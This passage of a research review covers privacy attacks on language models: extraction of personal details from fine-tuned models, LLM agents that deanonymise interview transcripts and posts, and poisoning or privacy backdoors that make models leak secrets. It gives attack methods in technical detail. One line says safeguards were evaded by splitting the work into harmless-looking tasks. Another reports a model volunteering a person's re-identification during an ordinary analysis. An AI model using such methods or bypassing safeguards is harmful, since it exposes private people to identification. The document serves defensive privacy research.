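Differential privacy worked best on the smallest model and reduced quality only slightly. But the model trained this way produced far fewer names than the original model, which had not trained on the letters, so better privacy can't be the whole explanation. Models trained with differential privacy sometimes repeated themselves, which would also reduce the number of names. Preference training did much better on the largest model, though it offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

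Differential privacy reduced performance much more on a set of synthetic financial documents, where classification accuracy fell from 87% to 75% at ε = 6 and to 66% at ε = 2. The number of names the model produced hardly changed. The original model had produced just as many, probably because the names appeared earlier in the same documents. Differential privacy can't prevent a model from copying a name out of its prompt.

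Pretraining with differential privacy is harder still. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that it pretrained with an ε of at most 2. Google found no memorised text when it prompted the model with 50-token passages from the training data. But it said the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If Maria Keller's phone number appears in two sequences, the effective ε for her number doubles from 2 to 4. If it appears in fifty, the effective ε is 100, which gives no protection in practice. To protect people whose details appear many times, developers would have to group all the text about each person before training, which is very difficult with data from the open web.

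## Restoring identities to redacted medical and legal records

Hospitals, courts and companies often remove names, addresses and other personal details from records before sharing them. Someone with a redacted copy may be able to recover these details by querying a model trained on the original records.

### Extracting, reconstructing and choosing

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, distinguished three attacks by what the attacker has besides access to the model. Their main results are for a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters that they fine-tuned on real cases from the European Court of Human Rights:

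| Attack | What the attacker has | Goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Nothing else | Find any personal details from the training data | 23% of details found |
| Reconstruction | A text with the detail masked | Fill in the blank | 18% correct |
| Inference | The masked text and 100 candidates, including the right one | Choose the right candidate | 70% correct |

The researchers left out details that the original GPT-2 could already supply. In all three attacks, the attacker can see the probability of every possible next token.

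In a test on the Enron emails, the attack picked the right name about 70% of the time when that name was among the candidates it had generated, but it often failed to include that name. This suggests that finding the right name is harder than recognising it.

In *R.R.*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) improved the search by asking the model to repeat the whole redacted text with the blanks filled in, so that it could use the words after each blank as well as those before it. They then compared the fine-tuned model's loss on each candidate with the base model's. The method's first guess was right for 11% to 33% of masked details, depending on the model and dataset, which was about twice the rate of earlier methods.

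Both experiments used public texts such as the Enron emails, which may have been in the base models' training data, so it is hard to tell how much of the leakage came from fine-tuning.

### Invented people with real questions

In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the personal details. They started with real medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned each one to a made-up person with a name, date of birth, email address and city. A language model then extended each question into a longer conversation that used these details. For example, the user might ask for help writing an email to a doctor, or for a list of nearby law firms.

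The personal details appear in the assistant's replies because standard supervised fine-tuning calculates the loss only on replies. This makes memorisation more likely than in Szep and colleagues' hospital experiment, where names appeared only in the input. Each invented person appears in about 2.7 medical or 2.5 legal conversations on average.

The attacker wants a particular person's email address, city or date of birth, and always knows the person's name. Furukawa and Oprea varied what else the attacker knows:

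- nothing more
- demographic facts, such as age and gender
- fewer than ten keywords about the medical or legal problem
- a summary of the problem in one or two sentences
- the general format of the training data
- the full record with the personal details removed

The last case amounts to undoing redaction. Blacking out details in a shared copy gives little protection if the model trained on the original.

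### How COVA finds a memorised detail

Furukawa and Oprea's method, COVA, first searches for plausible answers and then corrects for the model's general preferences.

The search has to look at complete answers because a memorised detail can start with an unlikely token. Suppose the model gives "maria" a probability of 0.6 as the start of Maria Keller's email address and "mk" a probability of 0.01. Hundreds of addresses could follow "maria", so the most likely complete one might have a probability of only 0.003. If the model has memorised "mk1978vet", the rest of that address might have a probability of 0.9, which gives the whole address a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The memorised address is three times as likely as the best one starting with "maria", but a search that keeps only the few most likely beginnings would already have discarded "mk".

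COVA works on many partial answers at once, extending each with the most likely next tokens and discarding any that break the format, such as a date in month 13. When it has 500 partial answers, it keeps only the best 300. It stops when no partial answer can rank above the finished ones it has kept.

The second step deals with answers that the model would favour for anyone. Models often guess 1 January as a date of birth, for instance. COVA compares each candidate's probability in a prompt about the target with its probability in a generic prompt that asks for the same kind of detail without naming anyone. In its simplest form, the correction is:

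corrected score = log P(candidate | prompt about the target) − log P(candidate | generic prompt)

In this example, with invented probabilities, Maria Keller was born on 14 May 1978:

| Date of birth | Probability for Maria | Probability for anyone | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1970 | 0.020 | 0.025 | −3.91 | −0.22 |
| 14 May 1978 | 0.004 | 0.00005 | −5.52 | 4.38 |

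Before the correction, the common date is five times as likely as the real one. But her name makes the common date slightly less likely than usual and the real date 80 times as likely as usual, so the real date ranks higher after the correction.

Meng and colleagues also correct for general preferences, but their attacker needs access to the base model. COVA gets both probabilities from the fine-tuned model.

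The correction works better for dates than for email addresses. In the first version of their paper, Furukawa and Oprea made a similar correction with the base model. It raised the share of birth dates found in the first ten guesses from 0.09% to 0.33%, but lowered the share of email addresses from 10.6% to 6.5%. Many addresses contain the person's name, which makes them easy to guess, and the correction penalises candidates that are easy to guess.

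COVA needs token probabilities, which the GPT-5 and Claude services don't provide, so it wouldn't work through them. Gemini provides 20, which could be enough for emails and birth dates because COVA never considers more than 20 tokens at a time for those. The search is also slow. A ten-token address could take several thousand queries, which a provider might notice.

### How often the attack works

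COVA found more details than the usual ways of generating text. Top-k sampling chooses each token at random from the most likely ones, while beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial answers at each step. The table shows how often the right answer was among 50 guesses for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the medical conversations. Each cell gives the percentages for top-k sampling, beam search and COVA:

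| Known besides the name | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted record | 11.2 / 15.5 / 17.5 | 12.6 / 18.0 / 20.0 | 0.3 / 1.9 / 3.0 |
| Summary | 7.8 / 8.6 / 18.1 | 8.5 / 15.3 / 21.0 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Nothing | 7.7 / 6.0 / 13.0 | 9.5 / 12.3 / 19.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.1 |

COVA's advantage over beam search is largest when the attacker knows little. On the legal data, given only a name, COVA found the right city within 50 guesses 36.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for beam search. When the attacker has a full redacted record, beam search does nearly as well as COVA for cities and email addresses.

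An attacker with 50 guesses still has to work out which one is right. With only five guesses and a redacted record, COVA found 9.9% of email addresses, 2.9% of cities and 0.4% of birth dates.

The first version of the paper compares more levels of knowledge on Qwen-2.5 7B, using COVA's search without the correction. These are the percentages of details found within 100 guesses, before and after fine-tuning:

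| Known besides the name | Email, medical | Email, legal | Date of birth, medical | Date of birth, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted record | 7.4 → 18.6 | 5.7 → 15.1 | 0.3 → 3.8 | 0.7 → 2.1 |
| Format of the data | 8.3 → 18.5 | 7.1 → 19.5 | 0.4 → 0.9 | 0.3 → 2.0 |
| Summary | 6.6 → 17.3 | 4.7 → 12.9 | 0.6 → 1.4 | 0.3 → 1.2 |
| Keywords | 6.0 → 17.4 | 5.0 → 12.6 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.2 → 1.4 |
| Demographics | 10.8 → 20.4 | 8.8 → 18.8 | 0.3 → 7.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
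| Nothing | 5.3 → 14.7 | 5.1 → 10.8 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |

Fine-tuning at least doubled the recovery of email addresses in nearly every case tested. A few keywords about a person's illness were almost as useful for recovering the addresses as the whole redacted record.

The birth-date results are much weaker than they look. The 7.1% in the demographics row comes partly from the model learning to calculate birth year from age. If someone knew a patient's exact age and the date of the conversation, 100 random guesses from the 365 possible birth dates would include the correct one 27% of the time.

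The email results may also include some guessing. One program generated all the invented addresses, so a model could learn patterns in the addresses and use them to guess those of people it had never trained on. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning can't separate this from memorisation. A better test would also try the attack on invented people who were not in the training data.

Larger models leaked more. In tests where the attacker had a summary, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed nearly twice as many birth dates as the 7-billion-parameter version. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter version slightly reduced its recovery of email addresses. Among models of similar size, Llama 3.1 leaked slightly more than Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek-LLM leaked much less. It also fitted the conversations least well, which may be why it memorised fewer details.

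Repetition had no consistent effect here, although it strongly predicted leakage in the GPT-2 experiments and in Makhlouf and colleagues' tests on Enron addresses. No detail appeared more than about ten times in Furukawa and Oprea's data, so the range may have been too small to show a pattern.

The first version of the paper also tested whether an attacker could recover the name from a redacted record, which almost completely failed. The right name was never the first guess, and it was among 100 guesses for only 0.42% of medical records, compared with 0.30% before fine-tuning. Even this test was lenient, because it counted the name of any user with a very similar record as correct. Furukawa and Oprea's attack can therefore add details about a person whose name the attacker already knows, but it can rarely identify the person in a redacted record.

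Lukas and colleagues were much more successful at recovering names, perhaps because the court cases mention the same people repeatedly in similarly structured sentences. Their attack also used the text after the blank, while COVA uses only the text before it.

### A test on real patients

Experimenting on invented people is safe, but real medical records are longer and more repetitive than a few chatbot conversations. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 American patients. They kept the notes in a secure research environment and had ethics approval that waived the requirement for patient consent.

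The researchers assume an attacker who knows who the patient is and wants the contents of the medical record. Unlike COVA, the attack needs only the model's output. They gave the model varying amounts of information about each patient, had it write a clinical note, and measured how much of that note matched the patient's real notes in runs of at least 30 tokens.

Public facts such as age, occupation and marital status revealed little, with only 4.8% of the generated text matching. The largest increase came when the attacker had the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, all of which might appear in an appointment reminder. With these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained memorised text, which came from an average of 2.8 notes. The same details appear at the top of each clinical note, so the prompt probably worked partly because it looked like the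 start of a real note.

The researchers also checked whether the generated notes revealed six sensitive diagnoses. They scored this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition ranks above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. With public facts, the average was 0.53. With appointment details, the average was 0.74, and the scores for abortion and HIV were 0.91 and 0.82.

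To separate memorisation from guessing, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The model did equally well on both groups with public facts, which gave no sign of memorisation. With appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data.

When the model's output mentioned an abortion or HIV in this test, it was correct at least 98% of the time. But about half the patients in each test group had the condition. Only 1% of patients in the training data had HIV, so an attacker checking patients at random would probably see a larger share of false positives.

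The amount of copied text also overstates the harm. About 36% of the memorised tokens under the appointment prompt were standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. Doctors copy old notes into new ones, and this repetition probably helped the model memorise private details. The researchers tested a model without post-training and included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, so a finished medical chatbot might leak less.

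### Scrubbing the training data

The most direct defence is to remove personal details before training, which researchers call scrubbing. A program tags names, addresses and other details, then replaces them with a mask.

Lukas and colleagues found that scrubbing reduced extraction and reconstruction on the court cases to 0%, and inference from 100 candidates to 1%. But they used the same tagging software to scrub the data and to measure leaks, so they could not count any kind of detail the software failed to recognise.

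Scrubbing also made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. The scrubbed model's perplexity on new cases was 16. The unscrubbed model's was 9, or 14 when the researchers masked the personal details in its output. Differential privacy left more leakage than scrubbing in every test except membership inference.

Furukawa and Oprea knew every invented detail in their conversations, so they could check what scrubbing missed. They tested Microsoft Presidio, a widely used scrubbing program. The results for the medical data were almost identical to those for the legal data:

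| Type of detail | Share of real details masked | Share of masked items that were real details |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Name | 100% | 69% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |
| Date or time | 100% | 13% |

Presidio left 38% of locations unmasked. It gave only 53% of locations the correct label, but a wrong label matters less for privacy if the program still masks the text.

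Presidio masked every date, but for each one it also masked about seven other items, including medicine doses and postcodes. A medical model trained on this data would lack information it needs to give useful answers. A less aggressive scrubber would preserve more doses but might also leave more birth dates in the data.

These figures measure what Presidio removed, not how much a model trained on the scrubbed conversations would leak. Presidio removed every email address, which was the easiest of the three details to recover from a name in the Llama test. Scrubbing should therefore work well against that part of the attack, but it would do less to protect someone's city.

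No scrubber in these tests was designed to recognise every indirect identifier, so someone could still use outside sources to link a scrubbed record to a person, even if the model had memorised nothing about that person.

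## Identifying people from anonymised text with language models

To re-identify someone, an attacker needs only a text about them and a source, usually a web page, that links details in the text to a name. The text might be a dataset that a platform released, a patient note that a model generated, or an anonymous forum post. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or to a model trained on the text, although a model can sometimes identify the person using information memorized during training.

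### How ordinary facts single someone out

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite a well-known estimate that ZIP code, birth date and sex are enough to single out 87% of the US population. Free text rarely gives all three, but it usually contains other details that work just as well. Suppose Maria Keller, the invented vet, posts anonymously in a country of 80 million people. The shares in this table are also invented:

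| What her posts reveal | Share of the remaining people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| She is a vet | 1 in 2,000 | 40,000 |
| She works in a particular district | 1 in 400 | 100 |
| She was born in 1978 | 1 in 40 | 2.5 |
| She studied in Vienna | 1 in 50 | 0.05 |

The last figure is the expected number of people who would fit all four facts by chance. Maria fits them, and the probability that nobody else does is about e<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 95%. This assumes the facts are independent. If most vets in her district had studied in Vienna, the fourth fact would hardly narrow the search.

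The attacker still needs a source that connects these facts to her name, such as a practice website with short staff biographies. A skilled investigator could always do this by hand, but it might take hours for each person, whereas language models with web search can do it in minutes.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. Its model Claude had interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The participants consented to the release, and Anthropic removed some identifying details beforehand.

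In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists using only the public transcripts and the web. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published work. A second model with web search then looked for matching publications and rated its confidence in each from "very low" to "very high". Li repeated the search until it produced no new matches rated "very high".

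Seven transcripts had a match with that rating. Li compared each transcript with the matching publication by hand, checking details such as the methods, timeline and team, and accepted six of the matches. That is 25% of the 24 interviews, or about 5% of all 125. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to those people.

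Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Some participants had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their skills or described uses of AI that might break a journal's rules, so being identified could harm them.

Li alerted Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard" and clarified the terms of consent in the dataset's description. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a similar answer in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews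 cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), adding that the company had not attributed any response to an individual.

But the interviewer had also told the workforce participants that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you". Someone could agree to publication on those terms without expecting strangers to identify them.

Other researchers have since tried to identify participants from the same transcripts. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists, named 11, and judged nine of those identifications correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%). They usually counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. None of these teams confirmed the identities with the participants, so the counts depend on the researchers' judgement.

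### Matching accounts at scale

Lermen and colleagues also ran tests in which they knew the right answers. They collected the posts of 338 real users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the users. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest:

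precision = correct names / all names given = 226 / 251 = 90%

recall = correct names / all people in the test = 226 / 338 = 67%

The agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

To find out which steps mattered, the researchers built a more controlled attack. It starts with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looks for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, again with direct identifiers removed. It has four stages:

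1. **Extract.** A model summarises what each person's posts or profile reveal about them.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the attack finds the 100 accounts with the most similar embeddings.
3. **Reason.** One model picks the best of the 100, and a stronger one checks the match.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives its confidence, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen threshold.

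A higher threshold gives fewer wrong names but misses more people. The table shows recall at two levels of precision:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The baseline adapts a 2008 attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It describes each person by 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as cities and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones.

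The large gap probably comes more from the models' ability to read free text than from better matching. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on real Netflix ratings, which the classical method can use directly. Each method received a few slightly altered ratings and had to find the right user among 1,000. With two ratings, the classical method succeeded 56% to 60% of the time, GPT-5 79% and Claude 4.5 53%. With eight, all three succeeded at least 97% of the time.

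Lermen and colleagues' attack became less effective only slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Extending the trend gives recall of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though the second figure is extrapolated very far beyond the pool sizes tested.

Everyone in this test had an account in the pool. A real attacker often won't know whether there is anything to find, which lowers precision:

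precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool, and R is the recall. W is the share of targets with a match whom the attack links to the wrong account, and F is the share of targets without a match for whom it still names an account. Suppose R is 50%, W is 1% and F is 2%. If every target has a match, precision is 98%. If only one in 100 has a match, precision falls to 20%, so most of the names are wrong.

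A strict threshold can keep F very low. In a separate test on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attack could still find about 9% of those who did, at 90% precision.

### AgentDoxx and identification from memory

The real interviews have no confirmed identities to check guesses against, so Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. They chose people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work, and gathered facts from web pages those people had linked to. GPT-5.4-mini used these facts to write interviews about AI at work. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers, such as the titles of a speaker's own books.

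The researchers tested 15 combinations of models and settings. Those with web search could make up to ten searches per interview but could not see results from r/IAmA itself. The five best combinations identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which an attacker can run without any provider watching for misuse.

Finding the right page was the hardest part. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time. The models' confidence ratings were also useful to an attacker. For six of the strongest combinations, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

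Three open-weight models could identify 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using what they had learned in training. Writing style can also be enough to identify someone. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no web access or list of candidates. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026) reports that 3,342 people wrote these reviews and that the other models tested scored between 5.4% and 48.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 also named the writers of 56% of 398 private reviews from other conferences.

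Telling a model to protect privacy makes it name fewer people, but does not reliably prevent them from being identified. Wen and Li tested such an instruction on 143 interviews in which at least one model had previously identified the person. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified nobody. But the person's name still appeared in Gemini's search results for 62% of these interviews, and it often described the person in enough detail for someone else to find them. An attacker running their own model can also leave the instruction out.

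A model may also identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of invented data tables with one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as what makes customers spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%.

### Chat and coding logs

AgentDoxx contains only interviews. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations from WildChat and from SWE-Chat, a public collection of sessions with coding agents. They asked whether an AI provider could recognise customers who switched to a service that forwards their prompts without account details.

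The attack compares the embedding of each anonymous conversation with those of earlier conversations from known accounts. The researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly identified 10% of users who had no earlier conversations on record. At that threshold, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the known SWE-Chat users and about 10% of the known WildChat users. The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people. SWE-Chat's coding users may be easier to recognise because they had more conversations on record, an average of 27 compared with seven for WildChat users.

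This attack finds an account, not a legal name, although the provider may have the name on file. Ko and colleagues tried to get names from chat logs. They selected 30 revealing conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked the direct identifiers and gave them to an agent with web search. The agent identified one person, and the researchers could confirm the match because that person's logs came from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users.

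### Rewriting text before release

Removing names and other listed identifiers gives little protection against these attacks. After Wen and Li ran the scrubbing program Presidio on the 143 interviews, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them.

A publisher can instead have a language model rewrite the identifying details. Li, Wen and Li (2026) describe a method called AURA in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. A model with web search first looks for details in the text that could help identify the person. Another model keeps rewriting the text until it can no longer infer those details, and AURA marks every passage that changed. AURA then returns to the original text and generates several sets of replacements for only those passages. It chooses the version that reveals least, or the more useful one if two reveal equally little.

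The researchers tested AURA on 53 real Anthropic interviews whose subjects an earlier attack had identified. They measured usefulness with 4,758 pairs of facts, each combining something about the interviewee with something the person did or thought. The last column gives the share of pairs that a model could still recover from the rewritten text:

| Method | People identified by GPT-5.1 | By GPT-5.4-mini | By Gemini 3 Flash | Pairs recovered |
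|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| Single rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Single rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Earlier anonymiser based on a language model | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA with GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
| AURA with Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 140 per token | 8 | 10 | 4 | 59.3% |

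AURA cut identification to between zero and seven people out of 53, but lost about a quarter of the pairs. Most of that loss was in details about who the interviewees were, and these versions kept 96% to 98% of the facts about what they did and thought. Losing those details is fine for a study of how scientists in general use AI, but less so for one that compares fields or career stages. The publisher can run AURA with an open-weight model, so the original interviews don't have to leave its computers.

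Rewriting has done worse in other tests. When Wen and Li paraphrased their interviews after running Presidio, average accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 45.9%. Pham and colleagues tried two rewriting tools on the chat and coding logs and found almost no benefit. In their test, one linked conversation was enough to expose a user, so the rewriting had to work every time. AURA offers no mathematical guarantee, and its test did not include the strongest models in AgentDoxx. A publisher can't recall copies of a rewritten text when a better model comes out.

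### People with a small public record

The highest success rates are for people who are unusually easy to find. Everyone in AgentDoxx had chosen to appear on a public forum and had a web page about them, and the Hacker News users had published links to their real names. Iyyer's results also depend on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. The model named the accounts behind 69% of comments by active Reddit users, who had each posted more than 500 times in the past year.

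How often models identify people depends heavily on the amount and kind of public information about them. In AgentDoxx, the models confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits. Another of Lermen and colleagues' tests matched Reddit users by the films they discussed in different forums. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users with one film in common across forums and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

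The 3.4% match rate for the real Anthropic interviews is therefore probably a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals than the 48% in AgentDoxx. That rate could be too low, because the researchers used a small model and discarded matches that didn't recur. The risk also increases when participants later publish the work they described.

Lermen and colleagues expect recall to be lower for people who are more careful about their privacy, but they see no reason for a well-calibrated attacker to make more false matches. That reasoning is less reliable when many targets have nothing online to find, as the precision formula shows. The attacker may then wrongly name someone who has a larger public record and happens to fit the description.

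A small public record also doesn't protect people from those who already know them. One of Maria Keller's colleagues could recognise her from a post about studying in Vienna and working as a vet in the district, without a model or a web search.

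## Poisoned examples that make a model leak other people's data

An attacker who can contribute training data can add poisoned examples that make the model memorise other people's records more strongly or repeat them more readily. This works even if the attacker has never seen those records. The attacker then recovers them by querying the trained model.

### Early attacks

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *Truth Serum* (2022). They realised that adding copies of a target record doesn't help with membership inference, because the model will then memorise the record whether or not the original was in the training data. The attacker needs the original's presence to make as much difference to the model as possible.

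Suppose a program classifies images by majority vote among the five most similar training images. To find out whether a particular cat photo was in the training data, an attacker adds four copies of it, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", plus an almost identical photo labelled "dog". If the original is not in the training data, the program classifies the photo as "dog" by three votes to two. If it is, it replaces the almost identical photo among the five most similar images, and "cat" wins three to two.

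Mislabelled copies have a similar effect on neural networks. Eight copies raised the share of target images that the attack correctly recognised as training data from 7% to 59%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The researchers also trained small language models on Wikipedia text containing invented six-digit secrets. In the strongest attack, the attacker chose the text just before the secret and added 64 copies of that text followed by zeros to the training data. The attacker then ranked all million possible numbers by the model's loss, corrected for numbers that would have a low loss under any model. The median number of guesses needed to find the secret fell from 9,018 to 230.

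*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) showed that the poison can enter the model before the private data does. The researchers trained Pythia models on a few dozen harmless-looking sentences with made-up numbers, then fine-tuned them on Enron emails with an invented 12-digit secret added. The models learned from the poison to memorise numbers in that kind of context. With 50 generic sentences, the attack recovered the whole secret about 10% of the time. It succeeded more often when the attacker knew what kind of text would surround the secret, and never without poison. The researchers let the attacker try after every training step, which a real attacker usually couldn't do.

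Two 2024 papers called *Privacy Backdoors* put the attack in a base model that the victim downloads. In one, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made a language model memorise a list of records before release. When the victim fine-tuned the model on a private dataset, its memory of the listed records that were also in that dataset grew stronger, while its memory of the others faded. In a test with personal details from a public dataset, this raised the share of training records that the attacker could identify from 4.9% to 87.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the attacker must already have the records, and learns only whether the victim used them.

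In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) edited the base model's parameters to create "data traps". Each trap copies one fine-tuning example into the parameters and then becomes inactive, so later training doesn't overwrite the example. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned model can read the example from its parameters. This worked for dozens of examples in image and text classifiers.

### How wrong numbers expose the right one

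*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a secret the attacker has never seen. Suppose a company's training data includes a record with Maria Keller's four-digit PIN, 4821. The attacker knows how the record is worded but not the PIN. They add records with the same wording and random wrong PINs, and find a way to make training raise the model's loss on these records instead of lowering it.

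The attack works because a model generalises from its examples. Normally, it can lower its loss on Maria's record by learning a loose pattern, such as that four digits follow these words and that 1234 is a common choice. That pattern also makes the attacker's wrong PINs likely, so training now penalises it. The model can still lower its loss on the true record by storing the actual PIN, 4821. Ruling out wrong PINs one by one would barely help the attacker, since eliminating 100 of the 10,000 possibilities raises the chance of guessing the right one only from 0.0100% to 0.0101%.

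The probabilities in this table are invented:

| PIN | Probability after ordinary training | Loss | Probability after poisoned training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4821 (true) | 0.002 | 6.21 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 4820 | 0.0008 | 7.13 | 0.000001 | 13.82 |
| 4871 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.000002 | 13.12 |

Al Mamun and colleagues found that success depends on the size of one loss relative to the others:

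ratio = loss on the true value / average loss on wrong values

In the example, the ratio falls from 0.88 to 0.02. Successful attacks in their experiments mostly had ratios between 0.01 and 0.06.

### Changing the training program or only the data

In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker changes the training program so that it minimises:

total loss = loss on ordinary data − α × loss on poisoned data

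The minus sign makes the program raise the loss on the wrong numbers, and α controls how strongly. Al Mamun and colleagues tested this on nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 invented secrets, such as social security and credit card numbers, with about 100 poisoned examples for each secret.

A secret counted as easy to extract if the model gave it a probability above 50%, which means an attacker has at least a 75% chance of seeing it in two attempts. Poisoning raised the share of secrets that were easy to extract from at most 1% to between 99% and 100%, and it hardly changed the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks.

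Few outsiders can change a company's training program, so the most realistic setting for this version of the attack is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own computers and exchange only parameter updates. When one of ten participants was malicious, 83% to 100% of the other participants' secrets became easy to extract. Two of the four defences tested failed to keep the malicious updates out. The best defence, AlignIns, compares the direction of each participant's update with the others. It removed the attacker without rejecting any honest participants.

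In the second version, the attacker supplies only data. The training program lowers the loss on everything it receives, so the attacker has to find text for which this has the opposite effect on the wrong number. They place a short string of tokens before the usual wording of the record and choose those tokens to minimise:

1 − cos(gradient for the poisoned text, reversed gradient for the wrong record without the string)

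An ordinary training step on the poisoned text then moves the parameters in roughly the direction that raises the loss on the wrong record. Bouaziz and colleagues used a similar technique to plant a response that never appeared in the training data.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's parameters or training program, but must know the format of the record. The examples in the paper also include the person's name. The attacker also needs their own surrogate model to calculate gradients. In the experiments, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's model.

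The table shows the share of secrets above each probability threshold for four of the nine models:

| Model | No poison, above 10% | Changed training program, above 50% | Data only, above 10% | Data only, above 30% | Data only, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3% | 100% | 94% | 74% | 57% |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6% | 100% | 98% | 79% | 64% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 76% |
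| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports a success rate of "up to 86%" for the data-only attack. This appears to be the average across the nine models at the 30% threshold, since individual results at that threshold range from 68% to 100%. The attack also worked on models that read images of invented medical forms.

The conditions favoured the attacker, partly because the models went through the training data 20 times, which encourages memorisation. The attack also depended on the amount of poison. In a test with one secret, the model gave the true number a probability of 9% after 50 poisoned examples and 44% after 100, but 500 or more weakened the attack. At 100 examples for each of 100 secrets, the poison would make up about 16% of the data used to fine-tune the Llama models. An outsider would struggle to supply that much, although targeting one person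 would require far less. The added strings may also look odd enough for a data filter to catch.

### What differential privacy stopped

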